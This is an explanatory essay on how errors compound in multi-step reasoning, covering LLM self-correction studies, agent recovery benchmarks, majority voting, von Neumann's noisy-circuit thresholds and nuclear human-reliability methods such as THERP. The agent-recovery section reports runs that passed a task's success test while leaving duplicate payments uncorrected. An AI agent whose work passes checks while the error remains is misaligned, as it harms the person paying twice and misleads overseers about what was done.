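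Strong models usually still reach the right answer after an error is planted in their reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), wrong arithmetic in an intermediate step lowered accuracy by 18% on average, but DeepSeek v3.2 fell only from 98% to 92%. Smaller models lost the most accuracy, and GPT-4o mini carried the wrong number through to the end without flagging it. A right answer does not always mean that the model corrected the error, however. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answered correctly even when the planted error had corrupted their written reasoning. The study therefore also hid the original question from some models, so that they could not ignore the written reasoning and solve the problem afresh.

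A model may also be able to correct an error and still not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 is 3" to real mistakes in long solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

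Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the share of errors a model recovered from was on average 64.5% lower when the errors were in its own answer than when the same errors were in a user's message. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of them in its own answer.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical answer in the usual collections of example answers contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical answer in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

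Planted errors probably make recovery look easier than it is, because a model's own errors tend to come from things it doesn't know. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Training results also suggest a difference between planted and real errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku and found that training on them didn't teach models to correct themselves. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained models starting from the openings of real failed solutions, and reports that they became better at recovering from early mistakes.

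Knowing where the error is doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four small open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers pointed out the error. It helps to also explain what is wrong. Wang and colleagues had the model that wrote the competition solutions try again wherever their panel had found a defect. The model corrected 39% of its wrong answers when told only which steps were faulty, and 49% when also told what was wrong with them. It also spoiled 5% and 4% of its right answers, respectively.

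The repair rate r is not constant either. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) interrupted two models as they reasoned, asked for their current answers, and let them continue for 256 more tokens. If a wrong answer had changed often in recent checks, Qwen3 corrected it 31% of the time and DeepSeek 28%. If it had stayed the same throughout, the rates were 10% and 5%. If each stretch of 256 tokens counts as a step and q is 1%, the two-state model would put DeepSeek on track 97% of the time at the higher repair rate and 84% at the lower. An error that survives the first few chances to repair it is usually one the model can't detect, so the chance of repair falls over time.

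### Errors that can't be undone

When an AI agent sends payments or changes bookings, its errors affect more than its own text. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, office and phone tasks. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had other models take over. The best of 12 models fully recovered in 16% of cases, and in 27% when it received a repair plan. The standard for full recovery was strict, because the agent had to fix the error, finish the task and, in customer service, follow the rules and tell the customer what had happened.

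Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues checked whether each error could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and couldn't settle the other 57. At least 15 of the 129 errors, or about 12%, were beyond repair, slightly more than the one in ten that made the product rule above apply again. The sample doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because they picked errors that still left something to repair.

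In one set of tasks, open models that had received a plan fixed the error in 57 runs but later undid the fix in 10 of them. In another set, 84 runs passed the task's own test of success, but 40 of those left the original error in place. These errors included duplicate payments, which matter to the person who paid twice even though they didn't change the test result.

### Moves that no later call can correct

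MAKER's design, in which each call sees only the current state, sets r to zero. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

Their remedy, LEAD, restores some of that context by having the model plan several moves at a time. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its plan began at that move, 74% of the time when the plan began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier.

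LEAD therefore votes among plans with different starting points, and it discards any plan that contradicts the moves already made. Pushkin and Abbé removed these features one at a time and measured how often the models solved the whole puzzle:

| Version of LEAD | o4-mini, 13 checkers per side | GPT-5.2, 15 checkers per side |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76% | 100% |
| Contradictory plans kept | 52% | 80% |
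| Plans cut to the shortest usable length | 28% | 32% |
| Plans from the current position only | 0% | 60% |

Combining plans from different starting points mattered most for o4-mini, and looking ahead mattered most for GPT-5.2. Discarding contradictory plans has a less certain benefit, since o4-mini did slightly better without this step at 12 checkers per side.

LEAD still leaves r at zero, because it settles a disputed move before making it and never takes one back. If a wrong move gets through, the rule against contradicting earlier moves keeps it in place. LEAD lowers q, especially at the hard steps, but the product rule still applies. Success in 76% of runs over 195 moves corresponds to an average error rate of about 0.14% per move.

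A system that could go back to an earlier step could recover from some errors, but not all. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had a model continue several times from the last sound step before its solution went wrong. Some of the new attempts reached the right answer, but for other problems every attempt failed.

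## How far can a signal travel through unreliable parts?

MAKER and LEAD surround an unreliable language model with an ordinary program, which carries results from call to call and counts votes without making mistakes. Computing reliably is harder when the parts that correct errors fail as often as the parts they correct. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine made entirely of unreliable parts can still compute reliably. He gave his lectures on the question, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, in January 1952, and they were published in 1956.

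The parts are gates, each of which takes in a few bits (values of 0 or 1) and puts out one bit by a fixed rule, such as "1 if both inputs are 1". A circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops, so that one gate's output can be an input to others. If each gate's output goes to at most one other gate, the circuit has the shape of a tree, and theorists call it a formula. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to the final output. Each gate independently puts out the wrong bit with probability ε, which corresponds to the per-step error rate e. A decomposition tree in which every answer is yes or no is a formula, with the root as its last gate.

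No such machine can be perfect, because its last gate errs with probability ε even if every earlier gate works correctly. "Reliably" therefore has a weaker meaning. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) requires that circuits can compute every function of yes-or-no inputs, however large, with the same fixed success rate above 50% on every input.

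### A chain of copies

The simplest circuit is a row of gates that each copy one bit. If ε is 1%, all of the first 50 gates work 60.5% of the time, as the product rule predicts. But the last bit is right 68% of the time, because a second flip undoes the first. Von Neumann derived this for a memory cell that keeps re-sending its own signal. It is the two-state model of recovery with the repair rate equal to the error rate, so the chance that the bit is right after s gates is

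a_s = 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)^s.

As the chain gets longer, the chance that its output is correct falls towards 50%, not zero. At 50%, the output no longer depends on the input, which von Neumann called "irrelevancy". A chain that always gave the wrong bit would be as useful as a perfect one, because one more gate could invert its output.

Errors are less likely to cancel each other when there are more possible values. Suppose each gate copies one of m values, and with probability ε an error replaces that value with one of the other m − 1 at random. The chance of a right answer after s gates is then 1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − mε/(m − 1))^s.

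| Possible values m (ε = 1%) | Right after 50 gates | Right after 500 gates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 10.3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 60.5% | 0.75% | 0.1% |
| Product rule | 60.5% | 0.66% | 0% |

The product rule is nearly exact when the answer could be any of a thousand numbers. It underestimates the chance of getting a yes-or-no answer right, but only because it leaves out answers that are right by luck.

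### How much information gets through

Since a coin toss scores 50%, accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the signal is left. Mutual information is a better one. It measures how far seeing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose the input X is a fair coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the output Z is wrong with probability δ. The uncertainty that remains after seeing Z is

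h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ),

so Z carries I(X;Z) = 1 − h(δ) bits about X. That is one bit if Z is always right or always wrong, and nothing if δ is 1/2. In the chain with ε = 1%, the output carries 0.92 bits after one gate, 0.56 after ten and 0.098 after fifty. An answer that is right 68% of the time has lost nine tenths of the information.

Later processing can't restore information that a gate has lost. In *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, Evans and Schulman (1999) found that a noisy gate passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information in its result before the noise, and that this limit is exact.

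The square comes from how information depends on a bit's bias, which is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, or 1 − 2δ. Noise in a gate multiplies the bias by 1 − 2ε. When the bias is small, the information is about 0.72 times the square of the bias, so the noise multiplies the information by about (1 − 2ε)². A strong signal loses a larger share of its information than a weak one. With ε = 1%, the limit is 96%, but the first gate in the chain passes on only 92%.

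### Adding up the paths

Unlike a chain, which has only one path, a circuit may carry an input to the output by many paths, which can make up for the signal lost on each. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a simplified version of Evans and Schulman's argument. It concerns a function that depends on all of its n inputs, and a circuit of depth d whose gates have at most k inputs each.

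1. For each input, there is a way to fix all the others so that the answer depends on that input alone. Let that input be a fair coin toss. If the circuit errs with probability at most δ, its output carries at least Δ = 1 − h(δ) bits about the toss.
2. A path through j gates contributes at most (1 − 2ε)^(2j) bits, and the output carries no more than the sum over all paths from the input.
3. Adding this up for all n inputs includes every path in the circuit. As long as k(1 − 2ε)² is at least 1, the sum is largest when the circuit is a full tree with k^d paths of d gates each.
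4. The output must carry at least Δ bits for each of the n inputs, so nΔ ≤ [k(1 − 2ε)²]^d.

Each extra level multiplies the number of paths by up to k and the information on each path by (1 − 2ε)². If k(1 − 2ε)² is above 1, the signal can survive, but the circuit needs a depth of at least

d ≥ log(nΔ) / log(k(1 − 2ε)²).

Without noise, the minimum would be log(n)/log(k). For functions with very many inputs, noise therefore multiplies the minimum depth by at least log(k)/log(k(1 − 2ε)²):

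| Gate error ε | Two inputs per gate | Three inputs per gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20% | impossible | 14 |

A circuit of perfect three-input gates needs at least 13 levels to compute a function of a million inputs. If each gate errs 10% of the time, the circuit needs at least 20 levels to be right 80% of the time.

If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, no depth is enough. The same argument then shows that Δ is at most 1/n, so for a function of a thousand inputs there is always some input on which the circuit is right at most 51.9% of the time. Solving for ε gives the condition

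ε < 1/2 − 1/(2√k),

which is 14.6% for gates with two inputs and 21.1% for gates with three.

This product is similar to bg from earlier, the number of branches at a node times the chance that an error passes up one level. A value of bg below 1 helped because errors faded before they reached the root. In a noisy circuit, a product below 1 means that the signal from the inputs fades too.

The method goes back to Pippenger's *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (1988). He noticed that a gate with error rate ε behaves exactly like one that tosses a coin with probability 2ε and otherwise works perfectly. At most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information therefore gets through, which gives the weaker limit 1/2 − 1/(2k), or one in three for gates with three inputs. His proof covered only formulas, where separate branches share no gates and so fail independently. In a circuit,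 one faulty gate can feed several branches. *Reliable computation by networks in the presence of noise* (Feder, 1989) extended the result to circuits, and Evans and Schulman then replaced 1 − 2ε with its square.

### Repair by majority

None of this shows that reliable computation is possible below these limits. For that, von Neumann had a construction. Make three independent copies of a bit, each wrong with probability x, and feed them into a gate that outputs the majority. As with three workers voting on a step, a perfect gate would err with probability 3x² − 2x³. The majority gate then adds noise of its own, so the new error rate is

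x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

With ε = 1% and x = 10%, one round of repair reduces the error rate to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to just under 1.1%. It settles at 1.03%, only slightly above the error rate of a single gate.

The repair fails when ε reaches 1/6. A perfect majority gate turns a bias of b into (3b − b³)/2, which is never more than 1.5 times b. The noise then multiplies the bias by 1 − 2ε. To keep any bias, the circuit needs 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1, which means ε < 1/6. Above that, the majority of three bits is always less reliable than the input bits. When ε is less than 1/6, the error rate settles at (1/2)(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))), or about ε + 3ε² for small ε.

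| Gate error ε | Right after 50 copying gates | Right after 50 levels of majority gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68.2% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 50.3% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 85.4% |
| 15% | 50.0% | 68.9% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

*Computing with Noise* (Mozeika, Saad and Raymond, 2009) treats the threshold as a phase transition, an abrupt change like those physicists study in magnets. Below an error rate of 1/6 per gate, a circuit can preserve one bit through any number of layers, and above it the signal decays exponentially. This threshold applies to circuits of unlimited depth. The paper adds that functions needing few layers can tolerate more noise, so a shallow circuit may still be useful with gates above the threshold.

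If the copies have to be fully independent, each majority gate needs three separate versions of everything below it, so repair over fifty levels would take about 3.6 × 10^23 gates. Von Neumann found the same tripling in his general construction and called it impractical.

Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of many lines and reads the bundle as 1 if nearly all the lines carry 1. To repair a bundle, the circuit splits each line into three, shuffles all the lines and feeds them in threes into majority gates. If a fraction x of the lines was wrong, about 3x² − 2x³ are wrong afterwards, plus any errors the gates add. The shuffle is essential because the three lines from one split share any error, and majority gates need inputs that err independently. Since no single gate decides the final output, the chance of a wrong result can be far below ε, the error rate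 of a single gate. For a fixed chance of error, the number of gates grows by a factor proportional to only the logarithm of the circuit's size, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024).

### Thresholds for formulas and for circuits

Preserving a bit is easier than computing with it. A repairing gate receives three versions of the same bit, but a computing gate combines different bits, and a single wrong input can make its output wrong, so its error rate can be as high as ε + 3x. Von Neumann alternated levels of computation and repair, and his proof worked only for ε below 0.73%, far less than 1/6.

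Hajek and Weller closed that gap for formulas in 1991. They proved that formulas made of three-input gates can compute every function reliably if ε is below 1/6, and can't if it is 1/6 or more. Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number of inputs k, for which the exact threshold is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Their proof that nothing works above the threshold reduces computing to remembering. If a function depends on more than 27 inputs, for example, some input must pass through at least four three-input gates before it reaches the output. More inputs force longer paths, so the formula has to carry a single bit through an ever longer series of noisy gates. At or above the threshold, no gate preserves that bit better than a majority gate does, and the majority gate fails.

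Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a noise threshold of (3 − √7)/4, about 8.9%, for formulas made of two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. Unger proved that the same threshold holds for formulas made of any two-input gates.

| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Circuits can't work at or above |
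|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Every formula is a circuit, so circuits also work below the thresholds for formulas. These results don't settle whether circuits work between the two columns. A circuit can use one gate's output in several places, which might let it tolerate more noise. But Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, know of no set of gates for which the two thresholds differ. They also proved that reliable computation, with formulas or with circuits in general, requires an amplifier, a circuit that makes a slight bias stronger. If an amplifier exists, along with an inverter that is right more than half the time, random mixtures of circuits can compute anything reliably.

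The amount of extra depth required is less certain. Pippenger estimated that von Neumann's method, with a gate error rate of one in a million, needs a level of repair after roughly every six levels of computation. In the worst case, each level of computation triples the error rate, so six levels raise it from one in a million to almost one in a thousand, and one majority vote brings it back to a few in a million. Evans and Schulman's lower bound is only about four extra levels per million levels of computation.

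### What carries over to decomposition trees

The limit set by the last gate and the effect of redundancy both apply to trees. A tree can't be more reliable than the step at its root, unless a mistake there happens to produce the right answer. As for redundancy, if each node in the 364-node tree gives a yes-or-no answer with a 1% error rate, the product rule gives a 2.6% chance that the tree contains no errors. How often the root is right depends on how the nodes use their three subanswers.

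If every node reports whether an odd number of its subanswers are "yes", any single error changes the result, and the root is right 50.03% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. If every node takes the majority and all the leaves answer the same question, the root is right 99.0% of the time, but all 243 leaves are used on that one question. A tree that has to combine many different facts and still be right when some nodes make errors needs both branching and repetition. If three people answered each subquestion without sharing any work, every node above the leaves would have nine subanswers, and the tree would grow from 364 nodes to 66,430. Passing one voted answer up from each node avoids most of this growth, but an error in the vote then affects everything above it.

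The sum over paths suggests that letting the original evidence reach the root by a short path as well as a long one could protect the signal with fewer resources. In *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) study a receiver that uses unreliable parts both to decode a message and then to draw a conclusion from it. If the second stage receives only the decoded message and the stages share the parts equally, the limit on how much information the parts can deliver is halved. In their analysis, this penalty disappears if the second stage also has access to the raw signal. A person near the top of a decomposition tree who can consult the source document is in a similar position.

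Even without noise, a signal can fade when each node has to fit too much into a short message. In *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion*, Banerjee, Karhadkar and colleagues (2022) compare noisy circuits to graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected points. Each added layer brings in information from many more points, but the message stays the same size. On one task that required distant points to exchange information, some networks began to fail at four layers. Banerjee and colleagues call the comparison a rough analogy, and it is at least as rough for people who write summaries.

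### Where the comparison breaks down

The thresholds are well above the 1% error rates in most of the examples so far, but they assume that gates fail independently. Von Neumann made this assumption because it was simpler, though he thought it "a good deal more realistic" that failures would depend on one another and on the state of the machine. Failures in real hardware are not always independent, since radiation can flip several neighbouring bits of memory at once.

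Majority voting can't repair errors that all the copies share, so the signal still decays. Suppose that at each level there is a 0.1% chance that all the copies of a bit flip together. The vote then preserves the wrong value. The shared value behaves like a single bit in a chain of copying gates with ε = 0.1%, and it is right 68% of the time after 500 levels and 50% of the time after 5,000. Adding copies doesn't help, just as drawing more samples from one language model doesn't help when the samples share a mistake.

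Answers in a decomposition tree are also rarely single bits. Having more possible answers can help, because independent errors are then less likely to agree. Tan and colleagues show that with q possible values, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the tolerable noise approaches (q − 1)/q as gates get more inputs. This limit is 90% for ten values, compared with 50% for bits. There is no such gain with only three inputs per gate, where they prove that computation works up to a noise level of 1/6 (16.7%) for three values, the same as for bits, and 13.3% for five.

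A spare value can be more useful as a warning. Tan and colleagues built two-input gates that compute with two values and use a third to signal an error. These gates tolerate noise up to 1/6 (about 16.7%), compared with 8.9% for ordinary two-input gates. In a decomposition tree, the equivalent would be letting people answer "I don't know". This helps only if they recognise when they don't know, and it gives no warning of an error that everyone shares.

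A circuit designer also knows what every gate is supposed to compute and how often it fails. Even a gate that is wrong 60% of the time is useful, because inverting its output makes it right 60% of the time. The model had error rates above 50% on the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping, but nobody could invert its answers, because a position can be wrong in many ways and the system had no list of the moves on which the model usually failed. In a decomposition tree, someone also has to choose the subquestions. If the split leaves out something that matters, every copy of the tree can answer its subquestions correctly and the majority answer will still be wrong.

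## How do safety engineers combine the chances of human error?

Nuclear safety engineers, unlike theorists of noisy circuits, can rarely assume that failures are independent or that their rates are known. One technician may adjust several of a reactor's backup pumps, valves and alarms, so the same mistake could affect more than one of them. Nobody has a long record of how often trained operators skip a line in an emergency procedure.

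Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make such errors. It developed within probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor and multiply the chances along each sequence. To do this, they need a probability of failure for every operator action as well as for every pump. The first large assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, included human errors. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor and turned down its emergency cooling. The inquiries that followed encouraged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983).

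### From a procedure to a probability

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The psychologist Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, which also worked on nuclear weapons. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, described it in a draft, and the final version followed in 1983. An analyst works through these steps:

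1. Split the procedure into actions and list the likely errors in each.
2. Look up a basic error probability for each one in the handbook's tables.
3. Raise or lower it for stress, experience, equipment and similar conditions.
4. Draw an event tree, which forks at each action into a branch for success and a branch for failure.
5. Multiply the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that whole sequence.

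This is the chain rule, and it assumes independence only if the analyst leaves the basic probabilities unchanged from one action to the next.

The tables give a 1% chance of omitting a step from a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick. The chance of misreading a number is 0.6% on a chart recorder and 0.1% on a digital display. The chance of picking the wrong switch from a row of similar ones is 0.3%, or 0.1% if the switches are grouped by function. Few of these figures come from counting errors in nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann extrapolated many from similar tasks elsewhere and relied on their own judgement where they had no data.

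Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, worked through the response to a small leak in a reactor's cooling circuit. For the part of the response outside the control room, a senior operator orders the work, and a colleague then does three jobs on three different levels of the plant. Each of these four actions has a 1% chance of being forgotten, so the chance that none is forgotten is 0.99^4, or 96.1%.

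Those figures are for a normal day. Bell and Swain doubled all four error probabilities because the operators would be under stress, and doubled the three for the outside jobs again because the operator would be wearing hot, awkward protective clothing. This lowers the chance of success to 0.98 × 0.96³, or 86.7%. The two adjustments more than triple the chance of failure, from 3.9% to 13.3%. Bell and Swain note that some analysts might find the repeated doubling too pessimistic.

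### Recovery factors

In THERP, a recovery factor is anything that might catch an error in time, such as an alarm, a later inspection or a second person. If somebody checks each of the four actions and misses one error in ten, the chance of an uncaught error in each action falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of failure on a normal day falls from 3.9% to 0.4%.

People who work side by side are seldom fully independent checks on each other. In the control room, Bell and Swain put the basic chance of misreading the pressure chart at 0.6% and multiplied it by five, to 3%, because monitoring a changing value under stress is harder than throwing a switch. A second operator who was just as accurate and fully independent would cut the chance of an uncaught error to 0.09%. But the second operator here is busy on the telephone and mostly trusts the person at the panel, so Bell and Swain assumed that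 this operator would miss 51.5% of the errors. The chance of an uncaught error is therefore 1.5%, about 17 times the figure for an independent check.

The control-room procedure contained 27 possible errors. Engineers who knew the plant judged that only nine would contribute to a system failure. They considered 16 others inconsequential and set two aside for separate study. Based on the remaining nine, the chance of success was 91.8%.

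Bell and Swain then added an alarm that sounds when a water tank runs low, to remind an operator who has forgotten the tank. They assumed the alarm works 95% of the time. This cuts the chance of an uncorrected omission from about 1% to 0.05%, but the success rate for the whole procedure rises only to 92.7%. Even a perfect alarm would raise it only to 92.8%, because the operator could still misread charts and graphs.

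Errors that nobody notices at once may still be found later. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position after a test, and the next test is three months away. In Swain and Guttmann's example, there are two monthly inspections between the tests, and each misses the error 5% of the time. These inspections reduce the chance that the valve is in the wrong position at any given moment to about 0.04%, most of which comes from the month before the first inspection.

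### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to show how much the effectiveness of a check depends on how people do it. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding upwards the second time helps, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. After a day's wait, the second calculation is practically independent of the first, but the person will probably still misunderstand an ambiguous instruction because they read it the same way.

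THERP divides this range into five levels. Let k be the chance that a person gets an action wrong when it is considered alone. If the previous action failed, the chance that this one fails too is

a + (1 − a)k,

where a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. A success makes another success more likely in the same way, so that a success rate of s becomes a + (1 − a)s. The formula looks back only one action, which Swain and Guttmann knew was a simplification.

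The table applies this to four actions with k = 1% each.

| Dependence | Formula after a failure | At k = 1% | At least one of four fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 1 in 475,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15.1% | 3.5% | 1 in 28,800 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 2.5% | 1 in 776 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 1 in 100 |

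If the procedure needs all four actions to be right, an analyst who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent will slightly overestimate the chance of failure. If the four actions are separate safeguards and an accident happens only when all of them fail, the same assumption can make the estimated chance of an accident too low by a factor of more than 100,000. This danger is the reverse of the one in a long chain, because multiplying the small error rates gives an implausibly small number.

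Swain and Guttmann gave an example of three actions with error probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about one in 67 million that all three actions fail, which they called "unbelievably low" for most human activities. The chance rises to about one in 38,000 if dependence is low between the first two actions and high between the last two.

In another of their examples, the errors are dependent because a technician uses the same test equipment to check the settings of three safety instruments. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of miscalibrating each one, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly. If that happens, the first instrument seems to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it. When the second also seems to need adjusting, the technician becomes suspicious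 nine times in ten and finds the mistake. Otherwise, the technician miscalibrates the second and third as well. All three are therefore wrong one time in a thousand (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

A larger mistake, like the 2,000-euro toll, would be easier to notice. Swain and Guttmann redid the calculation assuming that half the setup errors were large and that a technician would accept two large adjustments in a row only once in a thousand times. The chance of three wrong instruments then falls to about one in 2,000, which is still 500 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

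### Choosing a level

The handbook tells analysts to assume more dependence when actions are close together in time or space, when they serve the same function, or when the people doing them have similar training and status. When in doubt, analysts should choose the higher level of dependence. If two switches sit side by side and an operator normally turns both at once, an operator who forgets one will also forget the other, so dependence is complete. Dependence may be much lower for the error of turning a switch the wrong way, especially if the two switches turn in opposite directions.

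The values of 5%, 15% and 50% are also judgements. Swain and Guttmann first tried a logarithmic scale, which made joint errors too rare. They then tried equally spaced values of 25%, 50% and 75%, which made even low dependence too strong. They settled on values that would give "believable answers" and called them interim.

Oddly, when two actions have different error rates, the formula's result depends on which comes first. Suppose one action has a basic error probability of 1% and another 0.1%, with high dependence between them. If the action with the 1% rate comes first, both fail 0.5% of the time. If it comes second, both fail 0.05% of the time. The higher figure is five times the chance that the more reliable action would fail if done alone. This can be right if the first failure makes the next action harder, for instance by causing panic, but not if the two failures merely share a cause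 already included in their separate error rates, since they can't then coincide more often than the rarer one occurs.

### Minimum values for joint errors

Analysts can still calculate absurdly low probabilities if they miss a reason why people might fail together. Regulators and industry bodies therefore recommend a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors. The NRC's 2005 good practices suggested about one in 100,000. One argument for such a minimum is that an operator could have a heart attack, which tables of error rates for tasks like reading a dial don't cover.

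EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found no consensus on minimum values and proposed a set ranging from one in 10,000 to one in a million, depending on the situation. There is little evidence for any particular value.

Suppose a fault that needs an operator response occurs once a century at a plant, and damage follows only if all four actions in the table fail. If the failures are independent, damage is expected once in ten billion years. With a minimum of one in 100,000 for the combined probability of failure, it is expected once in ten million years, and with high dependence between the actions, once in about 78,000 years. A minimum value removes the least believable estimates, but engineers still need to work out how the actions depend on each other.

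Using a minimum can also distort the results. If many accident sequences end up at the same minimum, the analysis no longer ranks them correctly by risk, and it doesn't show a plant what to improve. The assessment also takes longer to run, because computers can no longer discard those sequences as negligible.

### How well the predictions have done

In the 1990s the British researcher Barry Kirwan tested THERP and two other methods against errors whose real frequencies were known. Thirty assessors, ten for each method, estimated the probabilities of 30 errors. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and no method was clearly more accurate than the others.

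That accuracy is respectable for ranking risks but loose for multiplying probabilities. If an estimate of 1% may be wrong by a factor of ten, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. For the procedure with four actions, the chance of at least one failure could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 34%. If an accident requires three errors together and all three estimates are ten times too low, their product is a thousand times too low, before accounting for any dependence between the errors.

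Later studies used full simulators. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews of operators would handle simulated accidents at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of ten. A follow-up at an American plant had nine teams. The organisers assigned most methods to two teams each to see how much teams using the same method disagreed. They disagreed considerably, largely because some had studied more closely than others what would make an action difficult for the crew.

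Neither study could test small probabilities directly. By the formula for error-free trials, 14 crews without a failure rule out only error rates above 19%. The American study had four crews, so it could rule out only rates above 53%. Simulators are better at showing which actions are hard and why. This helps in checking a method, because one that gets the reasons wrong may still produce a plausible error probability.

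Routine examinations offer much larger samples. An NRC project collected results from simulator examinations of plant operators, who failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. This is close to the 1% that THERP gives for omitting a step. But the 1.1% is an average over very different tasks, and the researchers warned against drawing direct conclusions about real accidents, where operators don't know in advance that they will have to respond.

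### What newer methods multiply

A review for the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found 72 possible tools for analysing human error and assessed 35 of them.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, replaces THERP's long tables with two starting values, 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity and available time. According to the NRC's step-by-step guidance, the analyst then adjusts for dependence and applies a minimum value. Multiplying many factors can push a probability above 100%. For example, a combined factor of 200 would turn 1% into 200%. When several conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore multiplies the odds of failure instead, which gives 67% in this example.

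The NRC's more recent IDHEAS methods start from the mental work an action requires. IDHEAS-ECA divides this work into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, doing it and coordinating with other teams. The action fails if any of these fails, so the product rule applies within a single action. If each of the five had a 0.5% chance of failure, the action would fail about 2.5% of the time.

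To account for dependence, the NRC has analysts ask how a first failure changes the situation for the next action. The failure may leave the crew less time, for example, or mislead them about the state of the plant. Analysts then recalculate the probability of the next error under those conditions, instead of picking one of five levels of dependence.

Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe a larger change. Older methods can require analysts to review tens of thousands of combinations of human errors. The new one looks for a believable cause that would make a whole group of actions fail, such as a crew that misunderstands what has happened, and gives that cause a probability of its own. If a shared cause has probability c and the actions otherwise fail independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and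 so on, then

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × …

If three actions each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together once in a million times when c is zero, but about once in a thousand times when c is 0.1%. At that value of c, adding a fourth action makes almost no difference, as with extra samples from one language model.

The analyst can set c to the lowest probability of a mental error among the actions in the group, provided that these probabilities are similar and cover the same cause. This is cautious because a cause that makes every action fail can't be more common than failures of the most reliable action. If no other cause seems likely, the analyst still includes the chance that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem, using five in 10,000 when there is less than an hour to respond and five in 100,000 when there is time for extra staff to arrive. Reviewers in April 2026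 found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of how it identifies the groups.

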